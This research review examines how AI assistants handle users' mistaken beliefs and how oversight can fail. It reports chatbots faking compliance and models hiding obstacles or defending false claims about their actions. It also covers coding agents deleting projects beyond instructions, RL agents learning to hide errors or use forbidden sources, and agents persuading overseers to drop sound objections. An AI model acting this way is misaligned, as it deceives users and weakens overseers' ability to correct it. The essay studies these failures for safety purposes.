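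Training can also help. Ruan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for correct inferences about the user and for good solutions. With ten turns of history, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in every subject. In one software case, a developer blamed a failed database connection on wrong paths to security certificates. The original model tried to tidy the paths, while the trained one found that the program wasn't passing on its security settings and recommended passing them explicitly.

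### What a model's marks can show

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, graded the answers against checklists that another model had written. It gave one point for each item the answer covered and none otherwise. A score of 37 therefore means that the answers met 37 percent of the requirements on average, not that they solved 37 percent of the problems. Nobody ran the proposed commands to check whether they fixed the error.

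On 300 sampled cases, the model's marks for solutions matched those of human experts 83 percent of the time, so it applies the checklists much as people do. This agreement doesn't show whether the checklists reward the right things. The instructions for writing them require an answer to refute the user's misconception explicitly, so an assistant that silently switched environments would lose points even though the program would run. A model that has just been told to infer the user's belief is also more likely to mention it, so part of the 13-point gain may come from saying that the user is wrong rather than from fixing the problem.

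Qwen3.8-27B also marked its own answers. Favouritism is more likely to affect its rank among the models than the difference between its separate and guided scores, because the same judge marked both sets of answers.

A more serious limitation for anyone designing an assistant is that the user is mistaken in all 390 cases, so a model that treated every request as suspect would never be penalized for a false alarm. Suppose an assistant objects to 80 percent of requests that contain a mistake and to 20 percent of those that don't. If 23 of every 100 requests contain a mistake, as in the real coding sessions, it would make about 18 justified objections and 15 unjustified ones. A fair test would mix mistaken requests with sound ones that look odd, and count both missed mistakes and needless objections.

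### When the user is wrong about the assistant

Users also make requests based on false beliefs about what an assistant can do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such requests in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could only read and write text. It could not open web pages, run programs or remember earlier sessions.

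The researchers used language models to search 11,429 English conversations about Python, then read the most promising ones themselves. They found 450 conversations with at least one request that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. The most commonly assumed ability was internet access, as when a user gave the chatbot a link and told it to study the page. Other users asked it to act as a calculator, run code or draw a picture. Some of these users may have been testing the chatbot rather than mistaken about what it could do.

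O'Brien and colleagues describe five ways in which it responded:

- *Refusing:* it said that it could not do what the user wanted.
- *Answering with qualifications:* it wrote a program to collect data from a web page, for example, and warned that the details depended on how the page was built.
- *Substituting another task:* it provided a program for drawing a graph instead of the graph.
- *Fabricating compliance:* it acted as if it had done the task. It told one user that it had set a reminder for a phone call, and gave others the supposed output of code that it had not run.
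- *Attempting the task without mentioning the limitation:* it worked out a sum or predicted a short program's output, sometimes correctly, without saying that it had used neither a calculator nor a Python interpreter.

A single conversation could contain several of these. Fabricated compliance can look like conforming because the user sees what they expected, but the assistant hasn't done the task. The person who asked for a reminder doesn't get one and has no reason to set one themselves.

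A user asked a chatbot for a program to analyse a weather dataset at a given link. The chatbot couldn't open the link, so it invented column names. When the program failed, the chatbot told the user to make sure that those columns existed, as if the problem were in the data rather than in its own guess.

Only refusals were distinctive enough for the researchers to count automatically. Refusals appeared in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 31 percent. The count leaves out milder warnings, such as a note about when the model's training data ended, so the chatbot acknowledged its limits somewhat more often.

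| What the user assumed | Conversations | Conversations with a refusal | Users who made the same kind of request in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can produce pictures or sound | 62 | 63% | 0% |
| It can run code | 84 | 36% | 10% |
| It can calculate like a calculator | 85 | 26% | 9% |
| It can open web pages | 221 | 25% | 18% |

A text-only chatbot can easily pretend to have read a web page, but a missing picture is obvious. This may be why nobody in the sample asked for pictures in a second conversation, while 26 of the 144 users who expected web access tried again. After seeing the chatbot fail, users may have learned what it could do, but some may also have stopped using it, which would remove them from the records. The researchers identified users by internet address, which is only a rough guide to who was typing.

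Many current assistants can browse the web and run code, so the same requests would often be reasonable today. But the fabrication problem persisted after the older models. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report on OpenAI's later model o3, which found that the model frequently claimed to have taken actions it hadn't and defended these claims when users challenged them.

New abilities also bring new misunderstandings. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, asked 31 people to use one of two commercial agents, Operator or Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or budget for their own development. Most managed these simple tasks, but the agents' abilities often didn't match what people expected. Participants were also overwhelmed by how much the agents communicated, and explaining every limit in advance would probably make that worse. O'Brien and colleagues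 suggest showing available and missing features in the interface, where users can check them without relying on the chatbot's description of itself.

### When users misjudge an agent's limits

False beliefs about an agent's abilities are more dangerous when it can delete files. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, examined 30 incidents that users of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI had reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. In each, the agent or its controls behaved differently from what the user expected, with real consequences. Yan sorted the incidents by what the user had relied on:

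| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A control existed, but the user could not see what it covered | 17 |
| The agent could do something the user did not know about | 5 |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced rule | 5 |
| The user understood a control correctly, but it failed | 3 |

In 27 of the 30 incidents, the user had a mistaken or incomplete understanding of the agent or its controls. In one of the other three, a Gemini CLI user had set 14 rules against dangerous commands and checked that they were active. The agent still deleted a branch (a separate line of work in the project), so the user needed working software more than a better explanation.

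The agent could not have corrected some of the misunderstandings. One Claude Code user stored safety rules in a project folder, expecting the agent to follow them whenever it worked there, but the product loaded the rules only when the agent opened files with a particular tool. The agent edited a file another way, so it never received the rules and could not know that the user was relying on them. It corrupted the file, and the damage spread to the backups. A planner that compares the user's model with the agent's would not help if the agent's model doesn't include how its own controls work.

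In other cases, the agent had the information it needed. A Claude Code agent tried to move some folders but failed because the destination wasn't empty. It then deleted the original folders, destroying five projects. It could have reported the obstacle and stopped after the move failed. A Gemini CLI user asked to see a list of old files before the agent deleted them, but the agent deleted thousands of current notes without showing the list. The instruction had no punctuation and was open to misreading, but asking the user to clarify it would have been a much smaller inconvenience than losing the notes.

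Yan found no report of anyone noticing the problem before the agent acted, and 16 users noticed only after it had done damage. This is partly because Yan's selection criteria excluded incidents that users prevented. One person classified all the reports, and the sample favours well-documented incidents. The counts therefore do not show how often coding agents go wrong or which product is safest.

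Telling an agent to stop did not always help. One user typed "STOP" after Gemini CLI began making edits they hadn't asked for. The agent stopped editing but ran a command to undo its changes, apparently because it took the order to mean that the user wanted the old files back. It didn't check whether the command would erase unsaved work. Afterwards, some users replaced written instructions with automatic checks that they could inspect.

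Asking every question in advance would not prevent all such surprises. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports on recordings of 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. Participants often hadn't stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against it. For a purchase, the agent can show the item before paying and let the user object, but before deleting anything it needs to show the list of what it will delete, because objecting after the deletion is too late.

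### Leaving obstacles out of the report

An assistant can also leave its user with a false belief after the work is finished. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file.

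Such an omission matters even if the assistant did everything else correctly. Suppose a user asks for a summary of six sales reports, but one file is missing. If the assistant summarises the other five without saying so, the user will probably treat the total as complete. Telling them about the missing file would take one sentence, and they need it to learn that they were wrong to think all six files were there.

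The result covers only two tests, so it does not establish that the newer models are less honest overall. It does show that models can get better at doing the work properly while getting worse at reporting it properly. A developer who measured only improper actions would have seen an improvement and missed the omissions.

### What developers ask their models to do

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values. In ordinary cases, instructions remain the clearest sign of what a person wants. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, summarises the change as asking models to understand an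 instruction's purpose before applying it.

By that standard, an assistant should consider why the programmer wants the Python package reinstalled before reinstalling it. The programmer wants the program to run, so the assistant should look for whatever is stopping it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two other relevant values. Models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, and they should strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An assistant that switched environments without saying so would get the program running but leave the programmer no better able to recognise the fault next time.

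When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the Spec, it already wanted models to understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback where appropriate. The company also limits how far a model may act on its own judgement. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI explains that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users, "even when some people might disagree with the result".

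These aims agree when the programmer would be glad to have the environment fixed. They conflict if the programmer adds, "Just reinstall it and don't change anything else." The assistant then can't achieve the purpose of the order without disobeying it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already support the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. Mowshowitz also considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the emphasis on intentions may change less than the announcement suggests.

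Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses many of the same points. It tells Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. If a course of action seems mistaken, Claude should say so but respect the person's final decision. Claude should also volunteer information the person would want, unless something more important weighs against it. If Claude declines part of a task, it may suggest another way to reach the goal, but it should not carry out a different task unless the person asks.

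Both companies' texts seem to favour telling the programmer who insists on reinstalling that the diagnosis is wrong, then doing as they ask. Reinstalling is harmless, and the programmer can change their mind when the error returns. The texts leave more room for disagreement if the programmer hasn't insisted. An assistant guided mainly by the user's purpose might switch environments at once and explain afterwards, while one guided mainly by the user's right to decide might explain first and wait. A sensible rule would take into account how easily the user can undo the change. Running a program once in another environment is easy to reverse, but changing the environment for a whole team may not be.

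Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal described in September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules. An assistant that knew switching environments would solve the problem, but lacked permission to switch, would have to stop. The draft therefore limits what an agent may do when it has better information than its user. The agent that deleted five projects after a failed move would have done much less harm if it had stopped when the move failed.

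### How far behaviour matches the rules

None of these texts shows how a model will behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When Microsoft published its draft, it had not yet used the text in training, so any resemblance between the draft and a current Microsoft model's behaviour would have another cause. Microsoft plans to have a revised version guide development from 2027.

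The available studies also don't test the rules directly. The WildChat conversations took place long before the current texts existed. BASIS tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released before the October Spec, so the model's low score with the plain request is not evidence against the new wording. The score does show that a model may be able to consider a user's belief but not do so unless asked. A rule that calls for good judgement will have little effect if the model doesn't identify the situations that need it.

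GPT-6.2's tendency to omit mention of obstacles conflicts with OpenAI's demand that models be truthful about what they do. But the model came out a few weeks after the new Spec, and OpenAI may have trained much of it before settling the Spec's final wording, so the omissions are weak evidence about whether the Spec works. They are better evidence that developers need to test for such behaviour, however clear their rules are.

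More specific instructions can help in the meantime, without retraining the model. OpenAI found that instructions added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions, and telling models to consider the user's belief improved most of their BASIS scores. But the Codex instructions protect only people who use Codex. A company that builds its own agent on the same model would have to write and test similar instructions itself.

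## When each choice helps or harms oversight

When an agent leaves an obstacle out of its report, the user can't do anything about it. This matters most if the user also oversees the agent by approving its work, stopping it, or giving ratings that shape its later training. An overseer has to tell good behaviour from bad, and both conforming to the user's expectations and correcting them can make that easier or harder.

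### When conforming exposes or hides a problem

Suppose an agent updates a company's servers every night. The overseer expects the same steps each time: back up the data, install the update, restart the machines and run the tests. If the agent always follows this routine, a night without a backup stands out, even to an overseer who doesn't know what went wrong. An agent that skipped the backup whenever it knew nothing had changed would save time, but a missing backup would then usually not be a sign of a problem.

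Say that one night in 100 has a fault, and that the agent departs from the routine on 90 percent of faulty nights. The value of a departure as a warning then depends on how often the agent departs from the routine when all is well:

| Departures on nights without a fault | Chance that a departure means a fault |
|---|---|
| 1% | 48% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 4% |

At 20 percent, the overseer would have to investigate about 23 unusual nights to find one fault, and would probably give up.

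This check works only if faults change what the overseer sees, so an agent that chooses its steps to look normal weakens it. If such an agent departed from the routine on only 10 percent of faulty nights, the overseer would miss the faults on the other 90 percent. Conforming therefore protects better against accidents than against an agent that plans around its overseer's expectations.

Conforming harms oversight when it hides a fact that would have changed the overseer's decision. Suppose a manager asks an agent to send the new price list to the usual clients, and the agent has read that a competitor bought one of them last week. If the agent sends the list as usual, the record looks like every other month's, so the manager approves it and has no reason to look again. The routine is out of date, and only the agent knows. Before conforming, an agent should check whether the overseer would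 still approve if they knew what it knows. Balanced planners skip this check because they do not penalize false beliefs.

### When correcting invites or defeats an objection

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a correction lets someone avoid a mistake. An assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote machine that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. A person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't.

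Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the person should never run it. If the assistant switches logging on first, the person can go ahead after a success and stop after a failure, which gains half a point on average. The assistant's best policy is therefore to switch logging on, and all of the benefit comes from the person's ability to stop after a failure.

A mistaken agent can talk a user out of a sound objection. For example, an engineer might refuse to let an agent delete an old database because the backup looks too small. The agent points to a status file that lists the backup as complete, and the engineer gives in. But the file is a week old, and the backup has since failed. The engineer was right to object, and that objection was the only thing keeping the agent from deleting the data.

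The agent may also gain from winning the argument. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a role-playing agent that recommended expensive brands to earn secret commissions. When a customer asked about this, the agent claimed those brands were of higher quality.

Developers can't spot this problem by counting the objections that remain. Suppose overseers raise 100 objections, of which 30 are sound. One agent's explanations persuade them to drop 80 percent of the unsound objections and 10 percent of the sound ones, leaving 41. Another agent's explanations persuade them to drop 80 percent of both kinds, leaving 20. The second agent seems to explain itself better, but it has talked overseers out of 24 sound objections, compared with 3 for the first.

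Too much detail can also leave no time for objections. Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. If the student spends the full hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it but has no time to suggest changes.

### Judging behaviour from incomplete evidence

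Lang and colleagues study what happens when an agent learns from an overseer who sees only part of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of attempts at a task. A program learns a reward function that accounts for their choices, and the agent trains to maximise that reward. Earlier theory assumed that people see each attempt in full, but they often see only a log or a final answer.

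Write τ for everything that happened in one attempt, and G(τ) for its return, the total reward by the overseer's real preferences. The overseer sees only O(τ), such as a log. Their belief function B(τ′ | O(τ)) gives the probability they assign to each possible course of events τ′ after seeing it. The return as it looks to the overseer is then

G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) · G(τ′), over every possible τ′

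The overseer usually prefers the attempt that looks better, but sometimes makes mistakes. They prefer τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[G_obs(τ₁) − G_obs(τ₂)]))

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Suppose also that the same events always produce the same log. With enough comparisons, the program then learns G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the agent. Let J(π) be the average real return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average return as it looks to the overseer. Training favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

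The overseer can be wrong in either direction:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under policy π.

If an overseer knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. For instance, if they knew that the agent always deletes its error messages, a clean log wouldn't reassure them. But nobody knows the exact policy of an agent that is still learning, so the agent can come to rely on habits its overseer hasn't noticed.

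### Why looking best can differ from being best

Lang and colleagues compare a policy π with the policy π\* that is really best:

- π shows *deceptive inflation* if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π\*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π\*). It looks better than the best policy and makes the overseer overestimate it more.
- π shows *overjustification* if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π\*) and J(π) < J(π\*). It makes the overseer underestimate it less, but performs worse.

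Their theorem concerns a policy π_obs that is optimal for appearances but not in truth, and a policy π\* that is optimal in truth but not for appearances. If the same events always produce the same observations, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π\*. The proof goes as follows:

1. For any attempt, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, because at least one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over attempts gives J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).
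2. π_obs looks better than π\* but is really worse, so J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π\*) > 0 and J(π\*) − J(π_obs) > 0.
3. Adding these two differences and substituting from step 1 gives [Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π\*)] + [Ē⁻(π\*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

At least one bracket in the last line must be positive. If the first is positive, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is positive, π_obs shows overjustification.

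The proof requires only that training reward what looks good. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone or make a false statement. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

However, an overestimate alone doesn't show that the agent chose badly. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best available action looks better than it is, because the overseer can't tell its result apart from an even better outcome. An auditor who finds that people overrate an agent still has to check whether the agent could have done better.

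### Hidden error messages

In the first installation example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a working copy of CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can suppress error messages so a failure doesn't appear in the log. The overseer dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses a further r points.

If only the drivers appear in the log, the overseer can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure, and assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure. The table shows the average returns if the installation works half the time, p_H is 0.5 and r is 1.

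| What the agent does | Real return (J) | Return as it looks to the overseer (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure scores −5, including the point for the drivers. But the overseer considers it equally likely that the agent stopped with 1 point, so it estimates the score at −2. An openly logged failure scores −4, and the overseer estimates it correctly. The agent therefore learns to hide its errors. The overseer overestimates the agent's score by 1.5 points on average, which makes this deceptive inflation.

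Hiding looks better than logging as long as p_H, the overseer's estimate of the probability that a bare log conceals a failure, is below 5/(5 + r). The more the overseer dislikes hidden failures, the higher r is. If r is 1, training favours the honest policy only when p_H is above about 83 percent. If r is 5, p_H only has to be above 50 percent.

But suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 percent of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. If p_H is 0.9, stopping looks to the user like a hidden failure and seems to score −4.4. The agent instead tries the installation and logs its errors, which scores −2.5 and looks no worse than that. The agent gives up 3.5 points to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is overjustification.

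Training would not favour stopping here at any level of suspicion, because an attempt with hidden errors looks far better than stopping if the attempt succeeds and the same if it fails.

### Needlessly long logs

In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can now try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation earns 5 points, and a failed attempt loses 1. By default, the log records failures but not successes. The agent can ask for a longer log that also shows successes, but the overseer would rather not read it, so choosing the longer log takes 1 point off a successful installation.

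If the log has no entry about NumPy, the overseer assigns probability p_D to the agent having installed it and 1 − p_D to the agent having skipped it. The table again uses a 50% chance that the installation works and excludes the points for Python.

| What the agent does | Real return | How it looks if p_D = 0.1 | How it looks if p_D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
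| Installs with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With a distrustful overseer, the agent learns to produce the long log. This is overjustification because it removes an average underestimate of 2.25 points but lowers the real return by half a point. With a trusting overseer, the agent learns to skip NumPy and let the overseer assume it is there. This is deceptive inflation, and it is also overjustification because it removes a small underestimate and performs worse.

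The agent switches between these policies at p_D = 0.3, but it never learns the best one, whatever the overseer believes. Skipping NumPy looks the same as a silent success and never produces a visible failure.

Both examples are small and constructed. The CUDA example has seven states, four actions and three steps, and a program plays the overseer in both examples. A real overseer could check whether NumPy was installed with one command. Lang and colleagues trained agents across a range of beliefs and penalties. The results matched the predicted switching points exactly in the CUDA example and in all but four cases in the NumPy example. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

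### Modelling what the overseer believes

A developer who knows what the overseer believes can interpret the overseer's feedback more accurately. The learning program can then treat the feedback as a judgment of what the overseer thought the agent did, rather than what it actually did. If the overseer approves of a clean log because they think nothing failed, the program learns that they like installations without failures.

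Even perfect knowledge of the overseer's beliefs may not be enough to identify their return function, because two different return functions can produce exactly the same feedback. Lang and colleagues call what remains undecided the ambiguity. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the overseer's feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. If they think both equally likely, 20 points for success with suppressed messages and 0 for ordinary success would fit their feedback as well as the true values of 10 and 10. An agent trained on the wrong values would go back to suppressing messages.

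Lang and colleagues tried this remedy in four settings in which ordinary training had failed:

| Setting | What ordinary training taught | What training with known beliefs taught |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, works half the time, p_H = 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, works 10% of the time, p_H = 0.9 | Try it and log errors | Stop after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, works half the time, p_D = 0.9 | Skip it | Install with the default log (best) |
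| NumPy, works half the time, p_D = 0.1 | Install with the long log | Install with the default log (best) |

Training with known beliefs found the best policy in three of the four settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, since under their theory the feedback in both CUDA settings leaves the true return ambiguous. Only the two NumPy results are evidence that the method works reliably, because the feedback there determines the true return.

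The program also had the simulated overseer's exact beliefs. Small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred return, provided there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, modelling beliefs can produce a worse policy than ordinary training would. Lang and colleagues construct a case where this happens even though the return function fits the feedback perfectly.

Real people don't assign probabilities to every sequence of commands an agent might have run. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that they think in terms of features, such as whether the software works. If R(ω) is how much the overseer values feature ω, then

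G(τ) = Σ λ_ω(τ) · R(ω)

G_obs(τ) = Σ ε_ω(O(τ)) · R(ω)

where λ_ω(τ) is how strongly the feature was really present, and ε_ω(O(τ)) is how strongly the overseer believes it was. In an early experiment they describe, people approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. A program with a good model of their beliefs would have learned that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

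Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible attempt can be built by scaling and adding the features that the overseer believes in after different observations. The overseer can be wrong about every attempt, as long as their beliefs vary enough. But if they never suspect a hidden failure, developers can't learn from their feedback how much they would mind one. In this set-up, developers can add simulated cases to the feedback, which could include a log that plainly suggests a hidden failure.

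This approach could resolve the CUDA example. Suppose the overseer cares about four features: whether the drivers are there, whether CUDA works, whether there was a visible failure and whether there was a hidden one. Successes with and without suppressed messages then have identical features, so the program can't value them differently, and the logs in the example provide enough information to work out all four values. This works only if the overseer doesn't mind suppressed messages after a success. If they do, the list is missing a feature that the program can't learn from their feedback.

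Nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to build a belief model broad enough to cover the person's real one. Their work is theoretical, and the proposal still needs testing on real people.

### Training language models on outcomes alone

Li and colleagues tested what happens when language models are rewarded for results regardless of how they got them. They trained three small models on tasks that included answering questions by searching and role-playing an agent that had made a mistake or was pursuing a hidden goal. In the search task, the models could also use a forbidden source that held the correct answers.

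| | Before training | After training on outcomes | After training with an adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: used the forbidden source | | | |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Role-play: deceived the user | | | |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% | 7.2% |

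In the search task, outcome-based training took the models from rarely cheating to cheating nearly every time. They presented the forbidden answers as ordinary search results in only 5 to 15 percent of cases, since the reward didn't depend on disguising them. In the role-plays, deception was already common before training, and it became less common in two of the three models. Outcome-based training therefore doesn't always make models more deceptive, but it seems most harmful when a hidden shortcut reliably earns the reward.

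The remedy uses another language model to monitor the agent by reading the full record of its actions. The monitor has to identify a suspicious action, quote the evidence and explain why the action is deceptive. A verifier checks that the quotation is in the record and supports the accusation. Each confirmed accusation raises the monitor's reward and lowers the agent's, so the monitor keeps learning as the agent changes.

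A monitor that didn't learn was much less effective. With one such monitor, the three models still used the forbidden source in 100, 99.7 and 37 percent of cases, because they found ways past it. A learning monitor smaller than the agent it watched worked about as well as a larger one, at least for Qwen3-8B, the only model Li and colleagues tested this way.

A model that avoided the forbidden source did not always complete its task. When Gemma-3-4B learned to look for deception in its own reasoning, it stopped using the source but answered no questions correctly. With the adaptive monitor, it answered 38 percent of them correctly without cheating.

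A monitor of this kind can catch the use of a forbidden tool because that use appears in the record. It would have more trouble with the agent that sends the price list to a competitor, since that agent does exactly what the manager asked. To detect the problem, the monitor would need information showing that the manager doesn't own the client. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether monitored models start to explain too much, so their results apply to deceptive inflation but not to overjustification.

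These tests used automatic scoring to assign rewards, but people can be misled too. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people with limited time or skill to overrate the models' answers and programs.

### When an honest assistant limits what people see

Emmons and colleagues show that even an assistant with the right goals should sometimes withhold information. They study assistance games, in which a person and an assistant want the same outcome but only the person knows exactly what that is. Each may also see things that the other doesn't. The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it takes an action that leaves them with less information than another action that would have done the same job.

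One reason for the assistant to interfere is to share what it knows. Suppose a person has to choose from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software on the machine. If two of the five available versions are compatible, a random choice succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, this rises to 100 percent.

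If the person knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, the short list gives them more useful information than the full one would. If they don't know, they may think the missing versions don't exist, and they can't catch the mistake if the assistant removes a version that would have worked. A note under the list, with a button to show the hidden versions, would avoid both problems. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose such interference and let users override it.

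The assistant doesn't need to interfere in this way if it can explain things freely and the person will understand. But explanations take time and people can misread them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist even for assistants that can send messages.

An assistant may also interfere to find out what someone wants. In another example, a person chooses between two computers, neither built for graphics work. The assistant makes one look as if it is, so that the choice reveals whether the person prefers such machines. This may help the assistant choose better later, but it gives the person false information. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the two can talk freely.

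A third reason is that people make mistakes. Someone has to pick one of two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth nothing, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better, so its reader expects it to be worth 4 points on average. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose less reliably when the difference in value is smaller. With their formula and β at 1:

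- *With the summary*, the person chooses correctly 98.2 percent of the time and gains 3.93 points on average.
- *With the manual*, they choose correctly 73.1 percent of the time when 1 point is at stake and 99.9 percent when 7 are. Their average gain is 3.86 points.

The summary does better than the manual, but by less than 2 percent. The formula doesn't include the manual's length or the effort of reading it. The manual does worse only because its readers sometimes learn that the stakes are low and then choose less carefully. The example shows that more information can lead to worse choices, but it is weak evidence about readers who face too much text.

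Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value depended on one quality the person could see and another the assistant might know. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only made the outcome worse. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding. When the person chose almost at random, the best approach was to hide four of the five products.

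An overseer should be wary of that last result. An assistant that underestimates a person's judgement will take decisions away from them and calculate that it is helping. It will also see fewer signs that it was wrong, because a person with only one option can't show that they would have chosen well.

### An experiment on real overseers

The evidence is strongest for harm from hidden facts, one of the four ways conforming or correcting can affect oversight. The theorem shows how training can favour hiding facts, and Li and colleagues found models exploiting what the reward did not account for. Evidence that too much detail does harm comes mainly from constructed examples. The logging example shows clearly why a correction can help, but it depends on the log being accurate and the person acting on it.

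None of this work tests whether routine behaviour helps people notice faults. The theorem also does not apply to an agent that talks its overseer out of an objection, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the overseer sees depends only on what happened. They deliberately exclude agents that give their own account of events.

An experiment could test all four possibilities together. Experienced administrators would review an agent's proposed changes to a test server, with limited time for each, and decide whether to approve them. The researchers would know which changes were harmful. In a third of the trials the administrator would have a fact wrong, in another third the agent would, and in the rest both would be right. The agent would respond in one of four ways:

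- conform without comment
- give a one-sentence correction
- give the same correction with evidence that the administrator can check
- give a full report of everything it knows

In trials where the agent had the fact wrong, its corrections would be wrong too. In trials where the agent and the user were both right, the agent would confirm the relevant facts instead of correcting anything. The researchers would also plant unrelated faults, such as a missing backup, in some trials of each kind.

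The main measures would be how many harmful changes the administrators approved, how many harmless ones they rejected and how long they took. Distinguishing a 10 percent approval rate for harmful changes from a 20 percent rate would take about 200 judgements of harmful changes in each of the 12 combinations, or 2,400 in total. Judgements of harmless changes would add to that total. More judgements would also be needed if each administrator reviewed many changes, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

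If routine behaviour works as a check, administrators should spot more of the planted faults when the agent conforms. Good corrections should reduce harmful approvals when the administrator is mistaken, without increasing them when the agent is mistaken. If a one-sentence correction passes this test only when it includes evidence, people need something to check more than they need an explanation. If the full report does worse than the single sentence, the extra detail is making administrators' decisions worse.

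The researchers could then train the agent on the administrators' approvals and repeat the experiment. If the agent gained approvals while more harmful changes got through, it would be learning to look good. Comparing its reports from before and after training would show whether it did this by leaving out facts or by arguing more persuasively.
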